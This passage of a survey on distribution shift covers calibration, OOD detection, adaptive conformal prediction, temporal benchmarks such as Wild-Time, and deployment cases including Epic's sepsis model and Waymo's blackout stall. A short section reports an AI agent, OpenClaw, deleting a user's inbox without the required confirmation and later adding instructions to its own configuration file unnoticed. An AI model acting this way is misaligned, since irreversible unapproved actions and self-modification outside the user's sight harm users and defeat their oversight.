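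Similarly, *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths problems to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, which improved calibration on two question sets from other subjects. Some miscalibration remained, and the paper acknowledges that calibration out of distribution is still difficult. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its method also preserves calibration when a language model moves from one set of questions to others. For images, it still relies on artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR. Each of these papers except the *Guide* tests its own method, so together they are better evidence that the problem persists than that any of them has solved it.

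Recalibrating for a new distribution may take few labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a finding that 50 labelled examples can recover most of the lost calibration. This is encouraging for a single shift, but someone has to notice each later shift and label another 50 examples.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Unlike calibration, which concerns how often a model is right, OOD detection concerns whether an input is of a kind that was in the model's training data. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes a classifier his group built for 54 kinds of stream insect, which ecologists count to find out what has polluted a stream. The classifier's accuracy was about 90%, but the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and samples also contain leaves and rubbish. In 2011, a simple detector of new kinds was wrong about 20% of the time, and he considered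 the classifier unusable without a better one.

The simplest detector flags any input whose softmax confidence is below some threshold. A second uses the energy of the logits:

E = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their size. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same 88% confidence as logits of 2 and 0. Their energies are −10.1 and −2.1, so an energy-based detector would treat the second input as less familiar. A similar method uses the largest logit as the score.

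Dietterich argues that size matters because a classifier learns features that help it recognise the known classes, and an object from a new class usually activates fewer of them. On this account, a detector responds to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. It would therefore accept an elephant with wings as an elephant, and might wrongly flag an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree.

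A third kind of detector measures distance. Let e be the vector of features that the network computes just before its logits, μ_c the average of this vector for class c, and Σ the covariance of the features. The Mahalanobis score is

min_c (e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

which measures how far the input is from the nearest class, while allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose that one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 0.5, and that they vary independently. A gap of 2 in the first then adds only 1 to the score, while a gap of 1 in the second adds 4.

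Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the same ranking measure as the AUC in the theory of detection. Random guessing scores 0.5. In an experiment that Dietterich describes, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 were familiar and 20 were new. The largest logit scored 0.72 and softmax confidence 0.67, while two distance-based methods scored 0.51 and 0.44.

Results also depend heavily on what counts as unfamiliar. Benchmarks such as OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests for these detectors, separate near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which do not. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox would be a near-OOD input and a page of handwriting would be a far-OOD input. A high score on far-OOD inputs is little evidence that a detector used with an insect classifier will flag insects slightly different from those in the training data.

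### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach is misconceived. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but confidence and energy indicate whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and feature distance indicates whether it represents the input unusually. An input can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs had no reason to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them. A better formula for the score would not fix this mismatch.

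In one of their experiments, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to separate dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537.

Li and colleagues tested how well any feature-based detector could do by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that, unlike real detectors, saw the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. The oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from a difficult set of new classes. Even with the largest model tested, which had trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse, mainly because they also gave weight to irrelevant features. Choosing the most useful features for one set of unfamiliar images improved detection with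 the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average. But this required examples of those images, and the features that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

Detectors based on logits wrongly flag some familiar images as unfamiliar when the images could reasonably have several labels, such as a photograph of a desk with many objects on it. When Li and colleagues compared only such images with images of new classes, the AUROC was about 0.6. These detectors also miss unfamiliar images that the model labels confidently. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

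They found the same with language. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another classified over 90% of the examples from two other datasets as familiar. But one of those datasets has the same task and the same three labels, so accepting its examples may be harmless if the model answers them correctly.

The usual remedies help only in some cases. Training a classifier to be unsure about a varied collection of images from outside its known classes improved detection on most of the tests for new classes. However, it cut accuracy by more than ten points on shifted images of the known classes, which the classifier ought to have handled. Li and colleagues tried another remedy, adding an "anything else" class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice,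 which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Another approach is instead to model the familiar data directly and flag improbable inputs. Li and colleagues object to this with a one-dimensional example. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and +2 the same probability density. Ranking values by how improbable they are under this model gives an AUROC of about 0.86, whereas ranking higher values as more unfamiliar gives 0.92. But the second rule requires some prior idea of where the unfamiliar values lie.

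This is also a problem for their own recommendation to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, this estimate requires assumptions about that other distribution, and in an open world those assumptions can't be complete. Theory also implies that detection is learnable only under certain conditions.

The best defence of existing detectors is that operators often care more about errors than about where an input came from. If a picture of a desk could have three labels, it may be sensible to send it to a person even though it is familiar. A dog in a raincoat should be labelled "dog" rather than trigger an alarm. Li and colleagues would agree about the dog, since they want researchers to choose between generalising to an input and detecting it. Dietterich, whose verdict a year earlier was milder, reported AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.91 for the largest logit,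 called learned features promising but incomplete, and hoped that foundation models would supply better ones. The oracle experiment suggests that they do, but slowly. The criticism still seems right about confident wrong answers on new kinds of input, which this defence of detectors does not address.

### Prediction sets and why order must not matter

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model, even one whose confidence estimates are inaccurate.

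Suppose an electricity company tests its demand forecasting model on 99 past days that the model did not train on, and records the size of each error. It finds the 90th smallest error, say 16 megawatts, and then gives each new forecast as a range of plus or minus 16 megawatts. If a new day is just like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true demand. For a classifier, the same procedure gives a set of labels, such as "cat or dog".

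The argument depends on the data being exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 days is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but drifting data do not, because the newest day is then more likely to have one of the largest errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, a 90% range is plus or minus 16.4 megawatts. If heat pumps spread and the standard deviation doubles to 20, the same range covers only 59% of days, while the company still advertises 90%.

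### Prediction sets that adjust themselves

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, solve this with one extra line. Let α be the miss rate the company wants, here 0.1, and let α_t be the rate it uses to build the set at time t. A smaller α_t gives a wider set. After each prediction the truth arrives, and err_t is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise. The update is

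α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, and α_t stays level on average only when one prediction in ten misses.

For any sequence of data whatsoever, and provided α_1 lies between 0 and 1, the average miss rate over T predictions satisfies

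|(1/T) Σ err_t − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (Tγ)

The proof is short. If α_t falls below 0, the method outputs a set containing every possible answer. Such a set cannot miss, so α_t must rise again. If α_t goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so α_t must fall. It therefore never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(Tα − Σ err_t)

The left side cannot be larger in size than max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ, and dividing by Tγ gives the bound.

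If α_1 = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. The miss rate could then be as high as 28% after 1,000 predictions, but at most 11.8% after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 reduces the bound to 19/T, which limits the miss rate to 11.9% after 1,000 predictions. However, a larger step makes the width of the sets fluctuate more.

In the electricity example, the fixed range would keep missing 41% of the time after the change. With γ = 0.005 and a large set of errors from before the change, the adaptive method would need about 100 predictions on average to reduce the miss rate to 16%. The rate would then continue to fall towards 10%, where the range is about plus or minus 33.

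Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, fixed sets failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive sets' coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%. The adaptive method did well on all 12 shares they examined, although the four they display are ones on which the fixed method clearly failed. They also predicted votes in about 3,000 American counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed sets' coverage dropped when the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive sets' coverage stayed near 90%. Performance still depended on how they measured errors. Coverage for the share forecasts swung much more widely when they stopped dividing the errors by the predicted size of the fluctuation.

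Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that established methods ignore changing environments. It assumes a stream that may never end, adjusts after every step, and needs no limit on how volatile the stream is. The theory of dynamic regret, by contrast, gives a useful guarantee only if total change is limited. Adaptive conformal inference can do without that limit because it guarantees less.

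First, Gibbs and Candès's method needs the true answer after every prediction. An electricity company learns each day's demand by the next morning, but a hospital may wait months for a diagnosis, and people may never check most of a language model's answers. Gibbs and Candès list delayed answers and answers that arrive in large batches as open problems.

The guarantee also covers only the average over time, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual guarantee. Coverage of 95% on 330 ordinary days and 45% on 37 crisis days averages about 90%, but the company needs its forecasts most in the crisis. Gibbs and Candès prove that coverage stays close to the target at individual times, but only by assuming that the distribution shifts slowly and follows a particular kind of random process.

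Finally, the sets can become uselessly wide. In the electricity example, α_t has to settle near 0.001, but a single miss lowers it by more than that. If a miss occurs when α_t is 0.002, it falls to −0.0025, and the next five sets include every possible level of demand. In the worst case, every new error is larger than all the errors used to build the sets, so every ordinary set misses. The method then meets its guarantee of 90% coverage by following each miss with nine sets that contain everything, and its sets provide no information.

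Using recent errors to build the sets makes this less likely, and in the share-price test the sets drew on the last 1,250 trading days. But the width of a set still depends on how good the model's predictions are. Gibbs and Candès therefore also recommend refitting the model at each step, which raises the separate problem of updating a model without damaging it.

### What to do after a warning

An operator may not know how to respond to a correct warning, because problems that need different repairs might produce the same low confidence score. Dietterich treats diagnosis and repair as separate steps that come after detection. If the cause is a new kind of insect, the repair is fairly simple, since someone can collect specimens, label them and retrain the classifier. If a new kind of obstruction blocks a car's camera, the car may need another sensor. A new hazard can be harder still, because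 engineers may have to work out when it arises and add quantities that the system previously couldn't represent to its description of the world.

According to Dietterich, only people currently detect such disturbances and compensate for them. Handing over to a person works well for identifying insects, because the specimens can wait until an entomologist has time to look at them. A car travelling at speed cannot wait. Its prediction set for an object ahead may accurately express its uncertainty by including every possible label, but the car still has to brake, swerve or drive on.

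## How fixed models fare on later data and in use

Handing doubtful cases to a person limits the damage from errors, but operators still need to know how long a model will stay good enough to use. Researchers can estimate this by training a model on old data and testing it on newer data, as if it had been in service in between. The model usually loses accuracy, though the loss varies widely between tasks, and some of it occurs because the newer data are harder for any model. Failures of deployed systems are harder to interpret. When a sepsis alarm, a fleet of robotaxis and an email agent failed in use, distribution shift was at most one cause among several.

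### Training on the past and testing on the future

Yao and colleagues recall that a model forecasting flu from internet searches did remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the true incidence by 2013. Their 2022 benchmark, Wild-Time, tests for this kind of decay on six tasks drawn from five datasets. One dataset contains the yearbook portraits, and another contains hospital records used for two of the tasks. The table gives ERM's score on unseen examples from the training period, its score on later data, and the best score by any method on later data. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the row on deaths, which gives the AUC.

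| Task | Years covered | ERM, same period | ERM, later | Best method, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of the student in a portrait | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 (weight averaging) |
| Land use in a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 (ERM) |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 (elastic weight consolidation) |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 (CORAL) |
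| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 (mixup) |
| Subject of a preprint, from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 (elastic weight consolidation) |

These scores come from a fixed split, which uses data up to a certain date for training and later data for testing. Yao and colleagues also ran a stream evaluation, which imitates a company that updates its model often. They trained a model at every timestamp, scored it on the next few, and averaged the results. Most findings were the same.

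The paper reports an average drop of 20% under both evaluations. ERM's scores in the table fall by less, about 11.5 percentage points on average, or 15% of their starting values. As with WILDS, neither figure measures how much performance a typical model loses, because Yao and colleagues chose only datasets with a substantial drop.

The comparison covered 13 methods: ERM, four continual learning methods (which update one model through the years in order), five domain generalisation methods, two methods that learn features from unlabelled images, and one form of weight averaging. GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL used overlapping time windows as domains, so 40 years of data with five-year windows, for example, would give 36 domains.

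Five methods share the best scores on the six tasks, and most of their leads over ERM are small compared with the variation between repeats. Over three repeats, the standard deviation of ERM's score was 6.2 points on the portraits and 9.0 on deaths. The best method beats ERM by more than one standard deviation of ERM's score only on readmissions and preprint titles. Elastic weight consolidation scored best on both, but it scored about ten points below ERM on the satellite images and eleven below on deaths. Yao and colleagues explain that updating a model in chronological order biases it towards the most recent years, which helps when next year resembles last year. An operator would have to know in advance that the data will change in this way.

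Errors did not always grow with time. Models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, although the later portraits were further from the training data.

Wild-Time's language tasks used DistilBERT, a compact model far weaker than today's, so its scores do not show the limit of what current systems can do. Researchers have since repeated the exercise with large language models and have also examined whether a drop in score means that the model is out of date.

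### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure ageing across industries. They define a model's age as the time since its last training, and took four standard kinds of model: a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. For each combination of model and dataset they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. The measure of ageing is

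E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error and t₀ is the date of deployment. A value of 1 means no change. If a forecast of waiting times is typically wrong by 10 minutes at first and by 20 minutes two years later, E_rel is 4.

Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but this does not show that 91% of all models degrade. The 32 datasets were not a random sample of what companies use models for. Fifteen recorded flight delays at American airports, eleven recorded share prices, four came from outpatient clinics at one hospital, and two recorded the temperature and humidity of Basel. The 128 results are far from independent, because the same storms affect several airports and share prices rise and fall together. Vela and colleagues also kept only combinations that predicted well at first, which left more room to get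 worse than to improve. The 91% figure also does not measure how much the models degraded. Some errors grew no faster than linearly, while others increased sharply after a long period of good performance.

Comparing models trained on the same data is more informative. In one case, a linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network trained on the same data worked for about a year and then broke down. Vela and colleagues conclude from such cases that ageing is separate from drift, that drift can trigger ageing but cannot fully explain it, and that the remedy is to change the models.

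Vela and colleagues are right that the amount of drift doesn't determine how much a model degrades. But ageing can't be wholly separate from drift. A fixed model has a fixed expected error on a fixed distribution, so if its expected error rises, P(X, Y) must have changed. Vela and colleagues looked for datasets with no abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but a model can depend on many other things. One possible cause is a slow upward trend. A random forest can't predict a value higher than any in its training data, so it will fall behind a rising share price however smooth the rise.

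Their own results include drift that a plot of the data would not reveal. Errors in predicting flight delays and waiting times rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, although the original data showed no visible seasons. When they trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, the cycle became stronger and its peaks higher. A longer history covers more seasons but also includes more outdated data. Choosing the interval between restarts in dynamic regret theory involves the same trade-off.

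Average error can also be misleading. In some cases the median stayed low while the gap between the better and worse deployments widened, so an operator who monitored only the median would have missed the change. Vela and colleagues say that regular retraining is harder than it sounds because it requires a trigger, a reliable automatic procedure and constant access to recent correct answers. Hospitals and others have preferred to avoid automatic retraining because of what might go wrong.

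### When test scores go out of date

A benchmark score is itself a measurement made on data from a particular period, and Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied how quickly it loses its value. They first checked that the text on which language models train really does change. For each year of three large collections of web text, they trained a separate small language model with 411 million parameters, then tested every model on every year. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of the model trained on year s, the excess loss is

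ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting L(t, t) accounts for the possibility that some years are harder to predict than others. The excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. It was larger for old models on new text, which is always the situation in deployment, than for new models on old text. Part of the change came from how the web was archived. The sharpest shift in the sources of the text came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, started to cover more sites.

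Suppose a model gets 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68% on questions from five successive years. A benchmark that pools the questions reports 64%. If the model gets 70% on the next year's questions, the pooled score is off by six points and the latest yearly score by two. Thomas and colleagues made this comparison for 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, on subjects such as biomedical questions, patents and software vulnerabilities. When they used old scores to predict later ones, the errors grew steadily as the old scores' age rose from one year to eight, and the largest errors grew most. Using the latest year's score instead of the average of all earlier ones cut the mean error by about a third. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the error more than doubled as the score's age rose from one month to twelve.

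Better forecasts also helped in choosing between models at yearly intervals, where methods that took time into account roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy. At monthly intervals, using the latest score improved the forecasts but not the choices. Much of the forecasting gain came from accounting for errors that the models shared, and a month of hard questions lowers every model's score without changing which is best.

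Most of this isn't evidence that the models became outdated. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored better on questions about later news, but worse on later papers in a task of predicting scientific citations. The news questions end in 2020 and GPT-5.6 came out in 2026, so it had almost certainly trained on text from the whole period. The scores changed because the questions did. An old benchmark score will mislead an operator whether the model became outdated or the questions changed, but retraining may not fix a score that fell because the task became harder.

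Recent training data usually helped. Thomas and colleagues compared pretraining on all earlier web text with pretraining on only the last five years. Pretraining on the last five years usually gave better predictions of the next year's general web text and biomedical papers, but had no clear advantage on preprints. Using the latest yearly test to choose between the two identified the better option 97% of the time. With a five-year-old test, this fell to 51% on general web text, close to chance, but hardly changed on the other two. They also fine-tuned a model to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities with a fixed number of expert labels. Choosing examples from the latest year instead of from all years raised accuracy in the following year by 2.6 points on average.

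All these forecasts extend a trend or assume that next year will resemble this one, so they would not predict a sudden break.

### Outdated models and harder data

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that benchmarks such as Wild-Time confuse outdated models with harder data, an ambiguity that Koh and colleagues had already checked for in WILDS. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy on data from time τ of a model trained at time t. They divide it by the accuracy of a model trained at τ itself, which they call the oracle:

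g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

The Temporal Adaptation Score averages the numerator and denominator of this fraction over the next few periods before dividing. In one test on the portraits, accuracy around 1970 was about 99% on pictures from the training period and 77% on later ones. The score was about 90%, so a retrained model would have reached only about 86% on the later pictures. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 came from harder pictures and 9 from an outdated model.

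Yao and colleagues attributed the drop in Wild-Time to shift rather than difficulty, after checking with ERM trained on both periods. The two positions are compatible if both causes contribute, but the share attributed to each depends on the oracle. There are only about 400 portraits per year, so a model trained on a single year might score badly for lack of examples. Iovine and colleagues also cap g at 1 when the older model beats the oracle, which could not happen if the oracle's performance were the best achievable.

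Their results suggest that frequent updates keep the drop in performance small. A model trained with ERM year by year and tested on the years just ahead averaged 94.7% on the training year and 91.8% on the later ones. That gap is about three points, compared with more than 18 for the single split at 1970. The comparison is rough because the yearly average includes decades when portraits changed little. In the worst year, the later score was 70.3%.

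Two further measures estimate how long a model lasts. The Stability Horizon is the longest time for which the model keeps at least a fraction δ of the oracle's accuracy. The Drift Horizon is the first year in which the running total of yearly deviations from the model's initial accuracy, ignoring the first ε of each, exceeds a threshold λ. With ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.15, deviations of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10 add 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08, so the total reaches 0.17 and passes the threshold in the third year. Because the Drift Horizon doesn't divide by the oracle's accuracy, it again fails to separate the effect of harder data from that of an outdated model.

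On the satellite images, a model that continued training on each new year had an average Stability Horizon of 5.1 years, but δ was 0.6, so a model still counted as stable after losing up to 40% of the accuracy it could have had. Its average Drift Horizon was 6.4 years. Most methods averaged around six years, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit to adaptation. But they followed each model for only six years and recorded a 7 whenever it did not cross the threshold. Eight of this model's ten entries are 7s, so its average mostly reflects the length of the follow-up.

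Each entry in the matrix scores a model that stops learning at time t, so the three measures show how well a snapshot maintains its performance over time. Despite the paper's title, none of them tracks recovery, which would require following one model through a shift while it updates and counting how long it takes to return to the oracle's level. The measures also need correct labels for the entire sequence, so an operator can calculate them only in retrospect.

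### A sepsis alarm at hundreds of hospitals

A retrospective test scores every prediction, but the records of deployed systems are less complete. They can show that a failure happened, and usually when, but seldom why, and people rarely record the cases the system handled adequately.

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital-records software company Epic Systems, recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction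 model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the alert threshold in the study, it raised an alarm in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Distribution shift could explain the model's lower accuracy at Michigan. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic built the model on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, so the Michigan study tested it in a different place and at a later time. But Karandeep Singh, a senior researcher on the study, gave another explanation in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. Singh did not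 think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that it answered a less useful question.

The timing matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the risk score may then rise. An evaluation that counts this rise as a prediction gives the model credit for the doctor's suspicion. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later Michigan study, which found that the model did no better than chance on data from before patients had received any tests or treatment. This flaw would have been present at the original hospitals in 2013, without any distribution shift.

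Isolating the effect of place requires the same definition of sepsis everywhere. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original model in the background at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the hospital does matter. Another study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters found worse performance where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, one possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. In that case, the worse performance would again be due to harder data rather than an unfamiliar distribution.

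There is no sign that the model got worse with time. Its coefficients are static, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes. At Michigan, one of the four health systems, its AUC was 0.63 in 2018 and 2019 and at least 0.65 about six years later. This is weak evidence, because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and it beat the first at all four health systems, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It uses a different type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each health system had tuned it on its own past patients. Because these changes were made together, the comparison doesn't show how much the local tuning contributed. Scores still aren't comparable between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37. In August 2025,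 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo suspended service at six that evening and resumed it the next day.

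The model seems to have recognised this situation, because Waymo's engineers had planned for broken traffic lights. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and occasionally send a request for a person at the company to confirm that they may proceed. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests at once that the answers came late.

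On this account, the cars had met dark traffic signals before, but not so many at once. Suppose that 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours and that each answer takes one minute. Seven people can handle the resulting 400 requests an hour. If a blackout makes every car ask once every ten minutes, there are 4,800 requests an hour, which takes 80 people. Each car's caution worked as designed. Waymo had set up its confirmation process during early deployment, and the failure came from the assumption that only a few cars would need help at the same time. Abstention and OOD detection have the same weakness whenever one event makes many cases doubtful at once.

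Gridlock contributed too. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) quotes a statement in which Waymo stressed that the power cut had jammed streets across the city. Some of the stationary cars may have been blocked by traffic, regardless of what their software had decided.

Waymo's count of 7,000 crossings is valuable because such records rarely include successes, but it comes from the company and doesn't show how many crossings needed human help. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, city records show that robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day. People had to move about 60 of the cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Dividing 1,600 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate, because a car could stop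 several times, or stop somewhere other than a dark signal.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, after cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Floods were foreseeable, since the Cyprus Mail article had named them after the blackout as one of the emergencies for which people doubted that robotaxis were ready. Two pauses in eleven months show that handling one kind of disruption doesn't guarantee handling the next. They don't show that such failures are common, since by then Waymo had over 4,000 cars in 15 cities and was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week. The mayor's office now believes that the cars do well in ordinary conditions and badly in unusual ones, and it keeps them away from large events. This protects the public by narrowing the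 distribution of conditions the cars face, but it doesn't make the model more robust.

### An agent that lost an instruction

The third case is the least well documented. It involves OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to their own email and files. Sheth and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenClaw started deleting the contents of a user's inbox without asking, although the user had told it to get confirmation before acting. The user could not stop it remotely.

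Their explanation involves context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context. When a long task fills the context, the agent replaces older text with a shorter version and continues. If the shorter version omits an instruction, the model cannot follow it. Sheth and colleagues relay the incident from another report and describe it somewhat inconsistently. In one place they write that compaction discarded the instruction, and in another, more cautiously, that the agent "lost or failed to preserve" it.

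If the explanation is correct, the software around the model caused the mistake by removing the one instruction on which the right action depended. This isn't distribution shift in the usual sense, because the emails could have been exactly like those in a test. Neither robustness to new kinds of email nor retraining would have prevented the mistake. A more direct repair would be to store such instructions where compaction can't remove them, or to make the email program require confirmation before it deletes anything.

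Distribution shift may still have contributed if the task was longer than those used in testing. An agent tested only on short jobs never fills its context, so the tests don't cover the compaction that a large inbox can trigger. The record does not show whether this happened, or how many other agents compacted their contexts that week without losing anything important.

Sheth and colleagues mention a second report about OpenClaw, in which the agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. The user noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. An agent can therefore drift even if the weights of its language model stay fixed, because it can rewrite the text that guides the model.

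## Long experiments on models that keep updating

Long experiments show that updating a model to keep it accurate as its data change can create new problems. Models that learn from unlabelled inputs often end up less accurate than if they had been left unchanged. Even with correct labels, a network that trains for long enough can become worse at learning anything new. Going back to saved weights or starting again with fresh ones helps in both cases but discards some of what the model has learned.

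### Learning from confidence

Test-time adaptation has no labels to learn from during use, so it needs some other training signal. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the entropy of the model's own predictions,

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. If the choice is between cat and dog, a prediction of (0.6, 0.4) has an entropy of 0.67 and a prediction of (0.99, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.06. Low entropy therefore means high confidence. Wang and colleagues observed that confident predictions were more often right and that damage to an image raised the entropy, so they expected that reducing the entropy would also reduce the errors.

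Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers, which contain less than 1% of its parameters. It handles each batch of images in four steps.

1. Each normalisation layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature over the batch, and converts a value x to (x − μ)/σ. These statistics replace the ones from training.
2. The layer multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift β.
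3. The network predicts a label for every image.
4. Tent works out how the average entropy of the predictions depends on each γ and β, then moves these a small step in the direction that lowers it. The change takes effect with the next batch.

The first step helps even without the others. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in clear training pictures, and fog changes these to 6 and 1. A value of 7 is above average for a foggy picture, but the old statistics would convert it to −1.5, while the new ones convert it to +1. On ImageNet-C, a copy of ImageNet with 15 kinds of artificial damage, new statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%, and the full method reduced this to 44.0%.

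The weakness is in the fourth step, where a model can satisfy the objective perfectly by always predicting one class. For example, in a batch of two cats and two dogs, if the model assigns 60% probability to the right answer each time, the average entropy is 0.67. The entropy falls to 0.06 if the model assigns 99% to all four right answers, but it falls by the same amount if the model assigns 99% to "dog" every time, even though half the answers are then wrong.

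Wang and colleagues knew that a single prediction has this trivial solution. They tried to prevent it by adjusting parameters that the whole batch shares, so that the method can't sharpen each prediction separately. But changing shared parameters can still push every image towards the same class. The result is adaptation collapse, in which a model that updates itself on unlabelled data ends up predicting only a few classes.

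Tent can also fail on a single difficult shift. A model trained on handwritten digits got 71.3% of house numbers in street photographs wrong, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. Tent makes a model more confident in its answers, and most of these were already wrong, so it probably reinforced the mistakes.

### Runs of 7.5 million images

Early tests of these methods restored the original weights before each new kind of damage. Later tests ran through the 15 kinds in a row, using about 750,000 images. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that these runs were too short. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), has runs of 7.5 million images. It applies two kinds of damage to each image and gradually weakens one while strengthening the other. They set the strengths to keep an unadapted network's accuracy roughly constant throughout a run, at 34%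 in the easy version, 17% in the medium one and 2% in the hard one.

Press and colleagues count a method as collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model, even if its predictions have not narrowed to a few classes. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

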